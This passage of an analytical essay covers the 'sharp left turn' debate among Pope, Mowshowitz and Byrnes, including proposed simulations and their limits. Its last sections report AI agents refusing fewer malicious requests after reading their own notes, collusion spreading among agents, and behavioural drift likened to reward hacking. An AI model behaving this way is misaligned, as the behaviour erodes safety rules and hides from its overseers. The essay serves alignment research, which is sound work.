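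In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz denies that a repeat would require all of Pope's conditions. He argues that the inner learner does not need a billionfold advantage if it is stronger where it matters, and that supervision does not help if it is too weak. Fitness has always supervised culture, since groups that discouraged reproduction, such as monastic orders, limited their own size. This supervision worked better when culture changed slowly. He also thinks AI systems that do AI research or seek out their own training data would resemble people who create better lessons for their children.

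Mowshowitz also argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring, so the opposite history should count as at least some evidence for concern.

Pope replied under Mowshowitz's post that the human break is evidence of a general danger only if the break would have been less likely without one. The disagreement is about how likely the break was without such a danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that learning systems in general share some factor that causes such breaks, and suppose the factor would have made the human break certain. If the break had a 90% chance of happening without the factor, observing it raises the probability of the factor from 50% to only 53%. If it had a 20% chance, the probability rises to 83%.

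Researchers can't get that number from human history, which happened only once. They could at least narrow it down for artificial populations by simulating many of them, with and without evolution's particular wastefulness, and counting how often each kind breaks.

### Byrnes on learning without supervision

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but does not find this reassuring. In *Sharp left turn discourse* he replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. The design works well in tests in Africa. Ev then leaves and returns in 2025, when humans have ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, none of which existed during the tests.

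In this story, the danger comes from people repeatedly generating ideas, selecting the ones that seem to work, and building on them without limit. Each round creates options that the designer never considered. As in Yudkowsky's argument, feedback from reality corrects people's beliefs but not their desires.

Byrnes also distinguishes imposed change from self-made change. When Ev's other creatures behave in surprising ways, the cause is usually external, such as a colder climate. Occasionally a species changes its own habitat, for instance by digging holes that alter the soil over a very long time. Humans have changed their world much faster and more radically. Ev is fictional, so this comparison of the two kinds of change is an intuition that no measurement supports yet.

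According to Byrnes, human inventions have come to satisfy inborn drives more and more directly over time, as the search hypothesis predicts. But he notes that individuals often refuse such rewards, citing his own lack of interest in cocaine. Someone who turns down a highly rewarding drug gives up inner reward and may gain fitness, which makes their learning shortfall negative. Simple simulated agents cannot foresee where a reward will lead and decide against it, so they may succumb to harmful inventions more readily than people do.

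Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can watch their systems much more closely. Byrnes takes this objection seriously, but he expects that people will eventually build AI systems that run the whole loop without human help, because such systems will be able to do more. In his comment on Pope's essay, he also argued that the AI industry as a whole could meet Pope's three conditions. Companies start training runs whose objectives leave out human values, competitors copy whatever scores best, and some developers test a model thoroughly only after its training has ended.

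In the reply to Mowshowitz, Pope had already objected to treating programmers as the counterpart of evolution, because programmers choose a training method for quite different reasons than evolution "chose" brains. This objection weakens Ev's story as evidence about AI, but it does not refute the underlying claim about unsupervised learning, which a simulation could test directly.

### What each view predicts

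Pope's account predicts that ability will jump when researchers switch on copying in a population whose members had previously learned only on their own. The jump should be larger if agents learn for longer in each generation. There should be little or no jump if the founders could copy one another well from the start.

On Kulveit's view, runs with the same capacity for copying could take off at very different times, because takeoff might depend on a particular invention. A population might also copy for many generations without anything remarkable happening.

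Mowshowitz's reply implies that the goal shortfall will grow as culture speeds up relative to births and deaths, even though selection never stops. A researcher could test this by making agents learn ten times as fast without changing the length of a generation.

By Byrnes's argument, a shortfall should appear even without evolution. Researchers could test this by writing the reward themselves, freezing it, and letting a population invent things for a long time. If Byrnes is right, fitness and reward will diverge further as inventions accumulate, and regular correction from outside will slow the divergence.

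*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* suggests a way to compare these views. It defines "slack" as the room an inner learner has before the outer process corrects it, and proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then testing both in a new situation. One commenter doubted that this would settle the dispute, because people on Pope's side might concede if there were a lot of slack but do not expect to find it, while people on Yudkowsky's side would not feel safe even with very little. The experiment would still show whether more frequent correction helps, and by how much in that setting.

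### Possibility, mechanism and size

A positive result could support the claim that an effect is possible, that a particular mechanism causes it, or that it has a certain size in other settings. Each claim needs different evidence.

Showing that something can happen takes the least evidence. If one population reliably loses fitness to things it invented for its own reward, then learning does not always correct such mistakes. Because this conclusion is only about what can happen, it holds however small the population was and whatever learning method its agents used, but it also gives no probability that an AI system will do the same. If a population doesn't lose fitness this way, that doesn't show that learning always corrects such mistakes, since another population might have invented something worse.

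A claim about a mechanism needs to be tested with controls, and it applies only to systems that have the same components. Here the components are a reward that differs from the outer objective, a search for ways to increase the reward, and options that increase the reward without serving the objective. The mechanism should still operate at other scales, although a larger search will find rarer options.

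Changing the learning algorithm is riskier. The paired Atari players failed largely because of how neural networks extrapolate, which is not a problem for every kind of learner. Researchers should therefore repeat a result with at least two very different kinds of learner before attributing it to learning in general.

Changing the reward is the most direct test of the mechanism, as in the proposed exchange of recordings between sweetness-seekers and warmth-seekers. If only sweetness-seekers are harmed, the cause may be something about sweetness in that world.

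Estimates of size rarely remain accurate after such changes. For example, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a model by Lam and colleagues of AI agents that learn from experience. In the model, the agents' behaviour drifts randomly from its starting point at a rate proportional to the variance of their experiences. Simulations showed substantial drift after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats this figure as a rough order of magnitude, because real experiences may vary much more or less than simulated ones. The same drift would take about 250 interactions if the variance were four times as high, and 4,000 if it were a quarter as high.

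### What most limits transfer

The people who design a simulation decide which artefacts are possible, so whether a population finds one that is sweet but useless mostly reflects their choice. If one recipe in ten produces such an artefact, almost any population will find one, and if no recipe does, none will. Researchers can vary the share of harmful recipes and report the share at which the break begins, but nobody knows what share of possible AI inventions would satisfy the systems' training and defeat its purpose.

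Simulated populations are also small. JaxLife, the simulator by Lu and colleagues, had at most 256 agents, and *TerraLingua* began each run with 20. If one object in 100,000 is a harmful temptation, a population that tries 1,000 objects has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a population that tries a million is almost certain to. A small population could look safe only because it had not tried enough objects. Small populations can also make the danger look greater than it is, because bad luck that would barely affect a large population can wipe out a small one.

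A third limit is that AI developers can change the reward after seeing the result. Griffioen and colleagues, for example, added a reward for mating after their first learning populations had nearly died out. Natural selection can also change a reward, but only through many births and deaths.

This remedy depends on noticing the problem, which was easy when the population was visibly dying out. The problem is harder to notice when agents have not yet learned to exploit a bad reward, because they still behave well. Griffioen and colleagues could also start again in a fresh world. A developer can retrain a model but cannot undo everything earlier copies have done in the real world.

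AI developers also have no formula for what people want from AI. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* can derive a reward that agrees with fitness because the simulation's fitness function is known. On the other hand, a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that language models learn from millions of accounts of what people value, a far more detailed guide than Ev's handful of drives. Byrnes replied that current models' good behavior cannot show whether their motives would survive long periods of independent learning, because they had not yet gone through any.

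### What AI agents now share with simulated populations

AI agents already work with lasting artefacts, such as documents, code and shared rules, that other agents will use later. *TerraLingua* was built partly to study this. Agents also pass on what they learn. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* describes two routes, from an earlier model to a later one and between agents that read each other's text.

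Some agents now also learn after release. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it could read its own notes, and Han and colleagues saw collusion spread through groups that could observe one another. *Agent Drift* (2026) emphasises that such changes in behaviour can happen while a model's weights stay the same. Agents write to a shared memory, read it back and act on it, so earlier changes can lead to further ones. The paper compares the result to reward hacking because agents keep producing fluent text and finishing tasks while they lose accuracy or neglect safety rules. The survey of threats to AI agents adds that such drift can build up over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no visible anomaly at any step.

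AI systems also help to build their successors. Pope discussed this in 2023 as a possible cause of a fast takeoff. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Pope thought AI systems that refine their own training data were riskier than those that improve training methods, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its architecture. He expected developers to manage the risk, partly because they can run experiments on existing systems first.

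Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that no public model could generate, select and accumulate ideas on its own to any significant degree, and noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI has since played a central part in proving famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but a computer could check every step of that proof. Byrnes's concern extends to fields such as law and military strategy, where no program can confirm that an idea is right, so a learner has to rely on its own judgement.

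Two of the five ingredients still differ in AI systems. The outer loop is training runs and companies' decisions about which models to keep, and both can respond much faster than natural selection. Many deployed agents also have no fixed inner reward, because their weights no longer change. A researcher would therefore have to compare their behavior with a chosen standard instead of calculating a goal shortfall.

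The control for origin is simpler in agents whose weights are frozen and whose notes contain everything they have learned. A fresh copy with the same notes is in the same state as the copy that wrote them, so the two will behave identically apart from chance, and authorship by itself cannot matter. To test whether the selection of notes matters, a researcher could give some copies the notes that an agent kept because they had led to success, and give others the same number of notes picked at random from everything it wrote. If the first group behaved worse, selecting notes for success would be part of the cause.
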